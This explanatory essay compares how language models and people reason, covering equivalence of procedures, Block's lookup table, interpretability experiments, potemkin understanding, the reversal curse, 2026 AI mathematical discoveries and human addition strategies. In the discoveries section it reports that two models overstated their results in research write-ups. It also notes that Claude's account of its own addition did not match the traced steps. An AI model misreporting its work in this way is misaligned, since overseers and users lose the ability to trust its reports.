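# How language models and people differ in reasoning: knowledge, arithmetic, spelling and self-explanation

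## What would it mean for a model to reason the way a person does?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They answer questions about law, cookery, chemistry and arithmetic, often with the answer an informed person would give. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the route models take to these answers, meaning the sequence of internal steps from question to answer. The models may work things out roughly as people do, reach the same answers in a quite different way, or have simply stored a great many answers.

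A nine-year-old, a pocket calculator and a language model all give 85 for 47 + 38. The child has probably used the schoolbook method: add 7 and 8, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add it to the 4 and the 3. The calculator represents the digits as high and low voltages and runs them through a fixed circuit. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, mentions two obvious possibilities for the model, a memorised table of sums and the schoolbook method. Other methods are possible too. Another child might add 50 and 38, then subtract 3. All of these methods give 85, so nobody can tell from the answer which one was used.

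### Weak and strong equivalence

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent when they also produce those outputs by the same procedure. Pylyshyn meant this strictly. The two systems must follow the same algorithm and build it from the same basic operations, as Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* explains.

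If a computer can do a task, it can do it in indefinitely many ways. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 126. One program that does this computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) and adds n. Another computes the same product and adds 2n − n. The two programs give the same output for every number, but the second performs a doubling and a subtraction that the first doesn't. Flanagan was willing to accept both as explanations of the computer. Buller objects that they describe incompatible processes between input and output, so at most one of them is true of a given machine. The objection seems right, at least if one wants to know how the machine gets from input to output.

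The same example shows how hard even weak equivalence is to establish. Anyone who stopped testing at 5 would have concluded that the machine just repeats its input. Nobody tests a language model on every possible question either, so it is useful to know the model's route to its answers, which helps predict the answers nobody has checked.

Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training an existing language model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up tests in which Centaur often still fit the human choices well after the testers had deleted the task instructions or made them misleading. People rely on the instructions to know what the task is, and Centaur probably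 wasn't relying on them in those tests.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of a machine that gives sensible answers but reaches them differently from a person. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argues against the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone types. He asks the reader to imagine all the conversations that two parties could type in an hour, of which there are finitely many. A very large team picks out the ones in which one party's replies make sense throughout and records them on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for the hour.

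The machine always has a sensible reply, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in the conversation belongs to the programmers who thought of the replies. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processes that produce it.

Block allows that intelligent beings may think differently from humans. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. In his view, one kind of internal process disqualifies a system from being intelligent, but many others do not. So a model could reason without reasoning the way a person does.

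The standard reply to Block is that no table could be large enough. Block himself roughly estimates 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott estimates that the table would need about 10^367 entries to cover a single remark by the questioner, even if the remark's length and vocabulary were limited. The observable universe holds only about 10^185 of the smallest volumes used in physics. Block answers that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

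Other critics challenge the example itself. McDermott argues that an automatic process could, in principle, turn a program that models a human mind into such a table, so it is not obvious that the table would lack whatever the program had. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) argues that we can identify the machine by its linguistic behaviour, without examining its inner workings.

Block's answer on size seems good enough when the target is a definition, but size matters a great deal for actual machines. A table of every sum of two two-digit numbers has only 8,100 entries, so a system that correctly answers 47 + 38 could have looked it up. A table for pairs of fifty-digit numbers would need roughly 10^100 entries, which is too many to store, so a system that reliably adds new fifty-digit numbers must be doing something other than lookup. Answers can therefore rule out a method,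 though they can't establish which method a system uses.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that on the most dismissive view, language models are real-world approximations of Block's machine. They think research on how models work internally has made that view hard to hold, but they accept that models store some passages of their training text word for word. The same model may therefore look up some answers and work out others.

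### What happens inside a language model

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads and writes as a single unit. Each token reaches the model as an ID number, so the model doesn't receive the letters of a word like "strawberry" one by one.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer changes the lists, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually a likely one. This run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To produce the next, the model runs again with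 the new token added to the text.

Researchers search the activations for features, which are patterns that stand for something identifiable, such as "ends in 5". Beckmann and Queloz describe one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge is mentioned in English, mentioned in another language or shown in a picture.

The stack has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass allows the same number of successive steps for an easy sum as for a hard one. Silent computation is work done inside forward passes, without writing out any intermediate steps. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer and can use them in later passes, much as a child jots down the carried 1. Developers now train reasoning models to do this at length. But a forward pass still produces each token of those steps, so if a model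 writes "7 + 8 = 15", we still have to explain how it got the 15.

### Four kinds of evidence about a route

Pylyshyn rejects the old complaint in psychology that nobody can get past weak equivalence because behaviour is all there is to observe. He replies that not all behaviour is of the same kind. A theory of addition has to produce the answer to a sum, while the time a person takes, their slips and their muttering are clues to how they produced it. A program that printed "85, after 2.1 seconds" might match a child's answer and timing without explaining how the child added. McDermott points out that Block's machine would need the same trick. A person takes longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the machine's table would have to store fake delays along with its replies.

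**Errors.** An answer of 75 to 47 + 38 suggests a forgotten carry, while 715 suggests that someone added each column correctly and wrote the two totals side by side. Pylyshyn cites work by Brown and Burton, who accounted for children's apparently random subtraction mistakes with a large set of detailed rules. Errors can also reveal the form in which people hold information. In an experiment that Dawson describes, Baddeley found that people who had just read a list of words tended to confuse the ones that sound alike, which suggests they were remembering the sounds.

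Different causes can produce the same mistake. A child who misreads 47 as 37 also gets 75, despite carrying correctly. To make a good case for one cause, researchers need many errors on problems chosen to distinguish between the possibilities. If a model never gets a two-digit sum wrong, there are no errors to analyse until someone gives it harder sums.

Effort or time can be evidence of how people reason. The classic case is an experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Buller recounts. Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds, waited two seconds, and asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. People took longer when the list was longer, so they were apparently not taking in the whole list at a glance. But the digit's position in the list made no difference. Sternberg inferred that people search the entire list even after finding the digit. This search is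 wasteful, and no one could have guessed it from the yes and no answers.

Pylyshyn warns against reading too much into how many seconds a task takes, because that depends on the machine. The important measure is how effort grows as the problem changes. A computer that can fetch an entry directly by its name needs about the same number of steps to look something up however large the table is. If it has to work along a tape, as in Alan Turing's original design, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. If effort grows in different ways in two systems, they are using different procedures, but if it grows in the same way, they may or may not be using the same one.

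Timing can also mislead because people interpret the instructions they are given. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to picture a map they had memorised and move their attention from one place to another. They took longer when the places were farther apart, as if they were scanning a real picture. Dawson reports that Liam Bannon got the same result, then changed the instructions so that people only had to give the compass bearing of the second place, instead of pressing a button when they "arrived". The effect of distance disappeared. The original times may have reflected what people thought the experimenter was asking them to do.

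Response time is nearly useless for studying how a model reasons when it answers without writing out its steps, because a forward pass does about the same amount of computation on 21 + 34 as on 47 + 38. Researchers have to use other measures, such as how quickly accuracy drops as the numbers get longer, or how many tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers.

Researchers who study language models have a large advantage over psychologists because they can measure and change a model's activations directly. One way to study activations is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from them. For example, researchers might collect activations from thousands of sums, label each with the last digit of the answer, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test, the activations contain information about the last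 digit.

Whether the model uses the information is a separate question. Beckmann and Queloz point out that any system that predicts text well is bound to contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, so finding such a correlation does not show that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor could estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand writing out a sum, but the child does not use that information to carry digits.

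Only an intervention, which means changing an activation and watching the output, can show that a model uses a representation. Anthropic researchers did this with Claude. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude answers "Austin", and features for Texas become active along the way. When the researchers swapped these for features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The swap should not have had this effect if Claude had simply memorised "Austin" as the reply to that question.

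Some interventions are weaker evidence than the Texas swap, which tested a prediction of one particular new answer. Anthropic's researchers also forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive what the model writes, but the feature never reaches such values on its own, so the test is weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strength.

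Even a good intervention shows only that a step matters, and the model may use other paths as well. Anthropic says that its method captures a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Comparing models with people is also difficult because nobody can replace the concept of Texas with California inside a person's head. Such interventions provide the most direct evidence about models, but similar evidence hardly exists for humans, so the human side of the comparison rests mostly on errors, response times and what people say.

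**Self-report.** People can often partly explain how they solved a problem, especially if they talk while solving it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave a man the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. According to Dawson, they broke his spoken thoughts into a chart of 238 states and wrote a program with 14 rules that reproduced about 80% of it. They matched his intermediate steps this closely using little more than a recording of his speech.

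The method suits only slow, deliberate thinking. Pylyshyn also points out that people leave out steps they took and sometimes give a rationalisation instead of what happened. The steps they do mention are worth checking.

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or explain its answer later if someone asks. Either account may be faithful, meaning it matches what produced the answer, or merely plausible. For example, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the steps that Anthropic had traced.

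### The same route at one level and not at another

The vision scientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what physical machinery carries out that procedure. Varma (2014) notes in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* that Pylyshyn, Newell and the psychologist John Anderson each proposed a parallel scheme. Weak equivalence requires two systems to match only on Marr's first question, what they compute.

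The distinction matters in arguments over whether language models can teach linguists anything about people. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, think models can. Their critics Resnik, Nair and Phillips reply that a match in behaviour is not enough to support conclusions about procedure or machinery. For the claim that models represent the nested structure of sentences, Futrell and Mahowald rely more on probes and interventions than on behavioural tests.

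A procedure can be described at different levels of detail. Two children might both add the ones, carry, and add the tens, but one remembers that 7 and 8 make 15 while the other counts up from 8 on her fingers. They share a procedure for working through the columns but add the digits in each column differently. Newell and Simon saw that a description can be too coarse, so that a single step contains all the real problem-solving, or too fine, so that each step looks arbitrary because the description doesn't show the plan behind it.

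On Pylyshyn's strict definition, a language model does not reason the way a person does, since it and a brain almost certainly do not share their basic operations. Richardson and colleagues rename this standard "hard equivalence" and set it aside. They would call two systems strongly equivalent to the extent that they share seven features of problem-solving, including making and revising attempts and tolerating uncertainty. Their definition may suit a scientist's months of work on a single question, but it is too loose for arithmetic, because two systems could both try, fail and revise and still add in entirely different ways. For arithmetic and spelling, it makes more sense to keep asking Pylyshyn's question, whether the two systems follow the same procedure, and to state the level at which their procedures are being compared.

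On the Dallas question, someone who reasons from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin takes the same steps as Claude. The two differ at a more detailed level, where Claude represents Texas as a pattern in a list of numbers, while the person may say the word under their breath. Someone who grew up in Dallas probably goes straight to Austin without thinking of Texas first.

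## Is a model's broad knowledge shallow?

Language models can define a haiku, a Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy, and few people could define all three without looking something up. Many critics accept that models know a great deal but call the knowledge shallow. They usually mean that a model can describe a subject correctly but can't do what a person who had learned it could do.

The most carefully worked-out version of this charge concerns exams:

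1. People who can define a concept can usually use it. An examiner who reads a good definition can therefore infer that the student understands the concept.
2. Models often define a concept correctly and then misapply it.
3. A model's good exam answers therefore do not support the inference that the examiner would make about a student.

This conclusion is about how strong a test score is as evidence. It does not by itself show that the model's knowledge is shallow, because a model that misapplies a concept may have some other difficulty with the task.

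### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) made and tested this argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In their view, exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one question is enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

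Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function that assigns 1 to every piece of text that is a valid use of the concept under that interpretation, and 0 to every other piece. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that a person might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that anyone with an interpretation in H who answers them all correctly must have f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a whole keystone correctly but its interpretation isn't f*. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades that looked like real settlements. Human exams are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people might.

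To test whether models do, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't.

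The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still got about 40% of both the writing tasks and the editing tasks wrong. In classification, they got about 28% of answers wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing (a reported failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing).

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students do pass exams by memorising definitions. It also argues that the scaling inflates the results, and halves all three rates to correct for this. But the paper it criticises describes scaling only the classification scores, so the two 40% figures don't need halving.

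The more serious complaint in the post is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that it predicted later success only modestly better. Neither reply includes a human error rate. Statistics teachers often meet students who can define a p-value but misread one, so people can also struggle to use a concept they can define. Even the critic doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, which seems right for rhyme schemes but less obvious for game theory.

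Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent by having each one produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then asking it, in a separate query, whether the concept applied. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so in under 2% and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. R1 had failed 39% of the writing tasks but rarely contradicted itself, so some of its misunderstandings may have been stable, like those of the person who thinks a haiku has a line of eight syllables. That would make R1 more like a confused student than the general argument suggests.

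In another test, the models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and then marked the answers. Their marks differed from the expected mark about 31% of the time. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then did not accept that answer when marking it. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such disagreement as a conceptual misunderstanding, and so treat the result as a lower bound. This seems hasty, since a tired teacher who marks a right answer wrong may still understand the subject.

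All the models in these tests are now about two years old. *KLEAR* (2026), a newer Korean-language test, compares questions that require the same knowledge but increasing amounts of application. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3% of the errors on questions requiring the least application and 76.9% on those requiring the most. The gap between knowing and applying therefore remains, but questions that require more application are presumably harder for people too.

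A model's broad knowledge can also lead it into error. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge altered definitions, some of which lacked an essential part. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The reasoning models had apparently used their background knowledge to fill in what was missing. The paper adds that people would also find some of these omissions hard to notice.

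### Predicting orbits without gravity

A system can predict something accurately without representing its cause. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and predicted them well. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also answered other questions, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

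Researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers.

According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The network's answers fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

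The result was similar for the board game Othello. Networks trained on millions of game records nearly always chose legal moves. But when one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Training had rewarded the network for predicting moves, and the network had kept track of about as much of the board as that required.

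These networks were small and specialised, so Vafa and colleagues also tested three large reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models can surely recite Newton's law of gravitation. However, the models were not told that the numbers were forces, and they had to write out hundreds of them as text. A physics student would probably spot the inverse-square pattern, but would expect to use a calculator for the arithmetic.

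In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the original failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. It never learned an accurate map of space, and without one it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

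Liu and colleagues instead gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise to its training examples so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force, as in Newton's theory. So the original result is weak evidence that predictors in general can't find deeper laws. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for when they limited the input, and someone studying an unknown phenomenon wouldn't.

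### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported a simpler failure, which attracted a lot of attention. They found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they invented celebrities and trained models on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could not then generalise to the reversed statement, which starts with the film and ends with her name. A person who had learned the sentence would see at once that it identifies both Barrington's film and the film's director, even if they took a moment to recall her name.

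*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. A model that learns to predict the next word practices going from Daphne Barrington to the film, but not from the film to her. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly.

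The reversal curse therefore seems to result from how a certain kind of training stores information. A model that has the sentence about Daphne Barrington in its prompt can answer either question, so it has no general inability to see that "is" works in both directions. People have a milder version of the same trouble. Most can say which letter follows L more quickly than which one precedes it, even though they know the alphabet.

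### When a failure is not ignorance

The alphabet example illustrates a general reply to the charge of shallowness. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish competence, the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, from performance, what a system actually does on a given occasion. Researchers readily point out that a model can perform well without being competent, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, they rarely consider that a competent model can perform badly.

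A test may require something besides the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether models distinguish the correct "every child has studied" from the incorrect "every child have studied". They asked the model which sentence is better English, and they checked which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because a model can follow a grammatical rule without being good at answering questions about grammar.

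Comparisons with people can also be unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps a varying number of times before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

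This reply can explain away too much, because if every failure might be due to the test conditions, no failure counts as evidence against competence. The reply is convincing when someone changes the suspected condition and the failure goes away, as in Lampinen's experiment and the one with the glow sticks. Nobody has shown this for most of the potemkin results. Writing an ABAB verse doesn't seem to require much besides knowing what ABAB means and finding rhymes.

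Millière and Rathkopf describe another mistake, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. It is the assumption that a model lacks real competence because it gets its answers differently from people. Their example is a model that has learned a general method of addition that no human uses. They argue that this model can add if its method works on new numbers, whereas a model with only a table of memorised sums cannot.

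They expect the objection that human thought is the only clear example we have, and that models learn from human text. They answer that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but should not be a requirement. That seems right for addition, where arithmetic settles whether an answer is correct. It is harder to apply to a concept like the sunk cost fallacy, where people set the standard for correct use.

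Both sides think that tests made for people can mislead us about models. Mancoridis and colleagues think these tests make models look better than they are, while Millière and Rathkopf worry more that human standards make them look worse. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) list the use of human tests among five assumptions of human likeness that shape research on models.

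### Degrees of understanding

If a model can explain a rhyme scheme but then fail to use it, looking for a single answer to whether it understands may be a mistake. Beckmann and Queloz propose three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence from inside the model. All three rest on the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect.

At the lowest level, called conceptual understanding, a model has a feature that unites different appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one example. Another is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for transport infrastructure, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. At the next level, understanding the state of the world, a model connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of what changes.

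At the highest level, principled understanding, the model has a compact mechanism that replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. The best evidence for this is a phenomenon called grokking. For a long time the network seems only to memorise its training examples, then it suddenly starts to get new examples right. By several measures it also becomes simpler inside, apparently because it has replaced the memorised cases with a rule.

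Beckmann and Queloz stress that cruder mechanisms survive alongside better ones. Millière and Rathkopf describe research in which a small network had formed a general method for a type of addition, but memorised answers kept interfering with it until later in training. Anyone who tested the network during that period would have seen mistakes and might have concluded that it had no general method.

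This account makes it less surprising that a model can be good at one task and bad at a closely related one, because different mechanisms may handle the two. It also means users can't tell from a correct answer whether a general rule or a rough association produced it. The levels are hard to establish, however. The clearest cases of grokking come from small networks on narrow mathematical tasks, and nobody has traced a large model's grasp of a subject like game theory in the same detail.

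### Discoveries in 2026

Language models made their first discoveries in 2026. Before then, sceptics also argued that models' knowledge was shallow because they had discovered nothing, whereas a person who had memorised as much would surely have noticed connections that no one had seen before.

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured, roughly, that waves can focus extremely sharply only for very short times. Human mathematicians had proved this "local smoothing" conjecture in two dimensions. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and the next day produced a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The proof depended on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

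On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample, found by an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind on a Hilbert space maps some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero point, into itself. Hilbert spaces have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. Claude's operator maps no such part into itself. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean proof passed three separate checkers. The audit also confirmed that the proof addresses Hilbert spaces, and not just the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

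A lookup table could not have contained these proofs, because nobody had written them before. A lucky run of plausible phrases is also an unlikely explanation, because one false step would have made the computer check fail.

An earlier result bears more directly on whether models connect what they know. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* explains that an OpenAI model found a better arrangement using algebraic number theory, a field that seems remote from the question. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics.

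Some of these discoveries may be less deep than they look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts may neglect problems with a reputation for difficulty, so some of these problems have easy solutions. Another mathematician, Wood, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the literature already contained very similar ideas, which the AI had not credited. But most mathematics draws on other people's ideas, and failing to credit them, though bad scholarship, is weak evidence of shallowness.

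The number of results also makes luck an unlikely explanation. On 6 October OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving or disproving general statements. Unfortunately, the release gives little information about how the model found its proofs, because only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

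Models have done worse when they aren't given a precise problem and a way to check the answer. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

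A model can fail in these ways and still have deep knowledge of mathematics. Choosing a promising direction and noticing that one's own result is weak are different skills from proving a theorem, and many good mathematicians would do badly at inventing training methods. But we would expect a person with such broad knowledge of AI research to have these skills, and the fact that the model lacks them is a reason not to generalise from its proofs.

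In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal criticised AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The proxy is fairly good for human mathematicians, since someone who spends years on a proof usually comes away with ideas that help elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues have a similar worry about exams, though theirs concerns definitions instead of research problems. But the medallists are mainly concerned with what mathematicians understand after the proof appears, and they could be right about that even if the model that found the proof understood it perfectly.

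### Three meanings of "shallow"

Critics who call a model's knowledge shallow may mean that it is brittle, that it is unconnected, or that the model uses it in an unfamiliar way, and each claim needs different evidence.

Knowledge is brittle if it fails when the task changes slightly, as when GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme but not follow it. Researchers can test for this by varying the task and counting the errors, preferably with people doing the same tasks. There is good evidence that models have been brittle, but it's unclear how much more brittle they are than people. A model can prove a theorem and still fail at something easy, so the 2026 proofs do not show that models aren't brittle.

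A model's knowledge could also be reliable but unconnected. A model might answer every question about Daphne Barrington correctly, however the question is worded, and still be unable to name her when asked who directed her film. The reversal curse is evidence of this. The failure to infer forces from orbits is weaker evidence, given what Liu and colleagues found. But a model that solves a geometry problem with number theory has connected two distant parts of what it knows, so it can't be true in general that models' knowledge is unconnected.

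An unfamiliar method can still be sound. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces both predict where Mars will be next month. Newton's theory is deeper because we can also use it to answer questions about forces, and it would be just as deep if a machine had found it by a method no physicist would use. Similarly, a model that adds using a combination of shortcuts no child learns may add well. Whether it does depends on how accurately it adds numbers it has never seen.

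## How do people add and spell, and how well can they say how they did it?

People also use shortcuts. An adult adding 36 and 59 without paper may work column by column, as taught at school, or may add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, or add 50 and then 9. The school method is only one of several that people use, so it poorly represents human arithmetic in comparisons with models.

### Ways of adding

Researchers distinguish four main strategies that children use to add, which *Materials count* illustrates with small sums. A child who counts all solves 4 + 3 by counting to 4, counting to 3, and then counting everything from 1 to 7. A child who counts on starts from 4 and continues "5, 6, 7". Splitting means breaking a sum into easier ones, such as solving 4 + 7 by adding 4 + 6 to make 10 and then adding 1. Retrieval means remembering the answer. Children tend to move from counting all to counting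 on, and later to splitting and retrieval, but the same child may use several strategies in one week.

By their own account, educated adults still work out many of the larger single-digit sums instead of remembering the answers. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) asked adults after each single-digit sum how they had solved it. Leaving aside doubles such as 6 + 6, they said they had remembered more than 80% of the answers up to 10, but 47% of the larger ones. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, found a bigger gap among 90 students in Geneva, who reported remembering the answers to 80% of the small sums and 24% of the large ones. When these students worked out a large sum, they usually split it at 10, so that 9 + 3 became 9 + 1 + 2.

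People have more ways to add two-digit numbers. Metcalfe's *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (2010) gives the example of 28 + 13, which people may solve by adding 10 and then 3. Others add the tens and the ones separately, or round one number up and correct at the end. Lemaire and Arnaud (2008) counted nine such strategies among the adults they tested. Heirdsfield (2002) found that students who were good at mental arithmetic chose efficient alternatives to suit the numbers, so skill seems to depend partly on knowing several methods.

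### How people choose a strategy

The best-known account of how children choose between remembering an answer and counting comes from the psychologists Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager (1984). In their theory, a child's memory links each sum to several possible answers, some right and some wrong, with different strengths. For 4 + 1, nearly all the strength belongs to 5. For 4 + 5, it may be spread over 7, 8, 9 and 10. The child searches memory and gives an answer if its link is stronger than a confidence threshold. If no answer passes after a few attempts, the child counts instead. Each answer the child gives, right or wrong, becomes more strongly linked to the sum, so a child who counts correctly gradually stops needing to count.

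Four decades later, Shrager rebuilt the theory as a small neural network. Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, trained the network to count and to add numbers from 1 to 5. It used finger-counting when its confidence was low. Early in training, its answers to 3 + 4 included 3 and 4, which repeat a number in the question, and 5, which comes next when counting "3, 4". With practice, 7 became its main answer and finger-counting fell to zero. If addition began before the network could count properly, it learned from its own miscounts and did badly for a while.

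The confidence threshold helps explain why equally knowledgeable people add differently. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* compared how undergraduates added when they could choose a strategy and when they couldn't. One group, the "perfectionists", could retrieve many answers from memory when they had to but did so much less often when they had a choice, apparently because they didn't trust the answers they knew.

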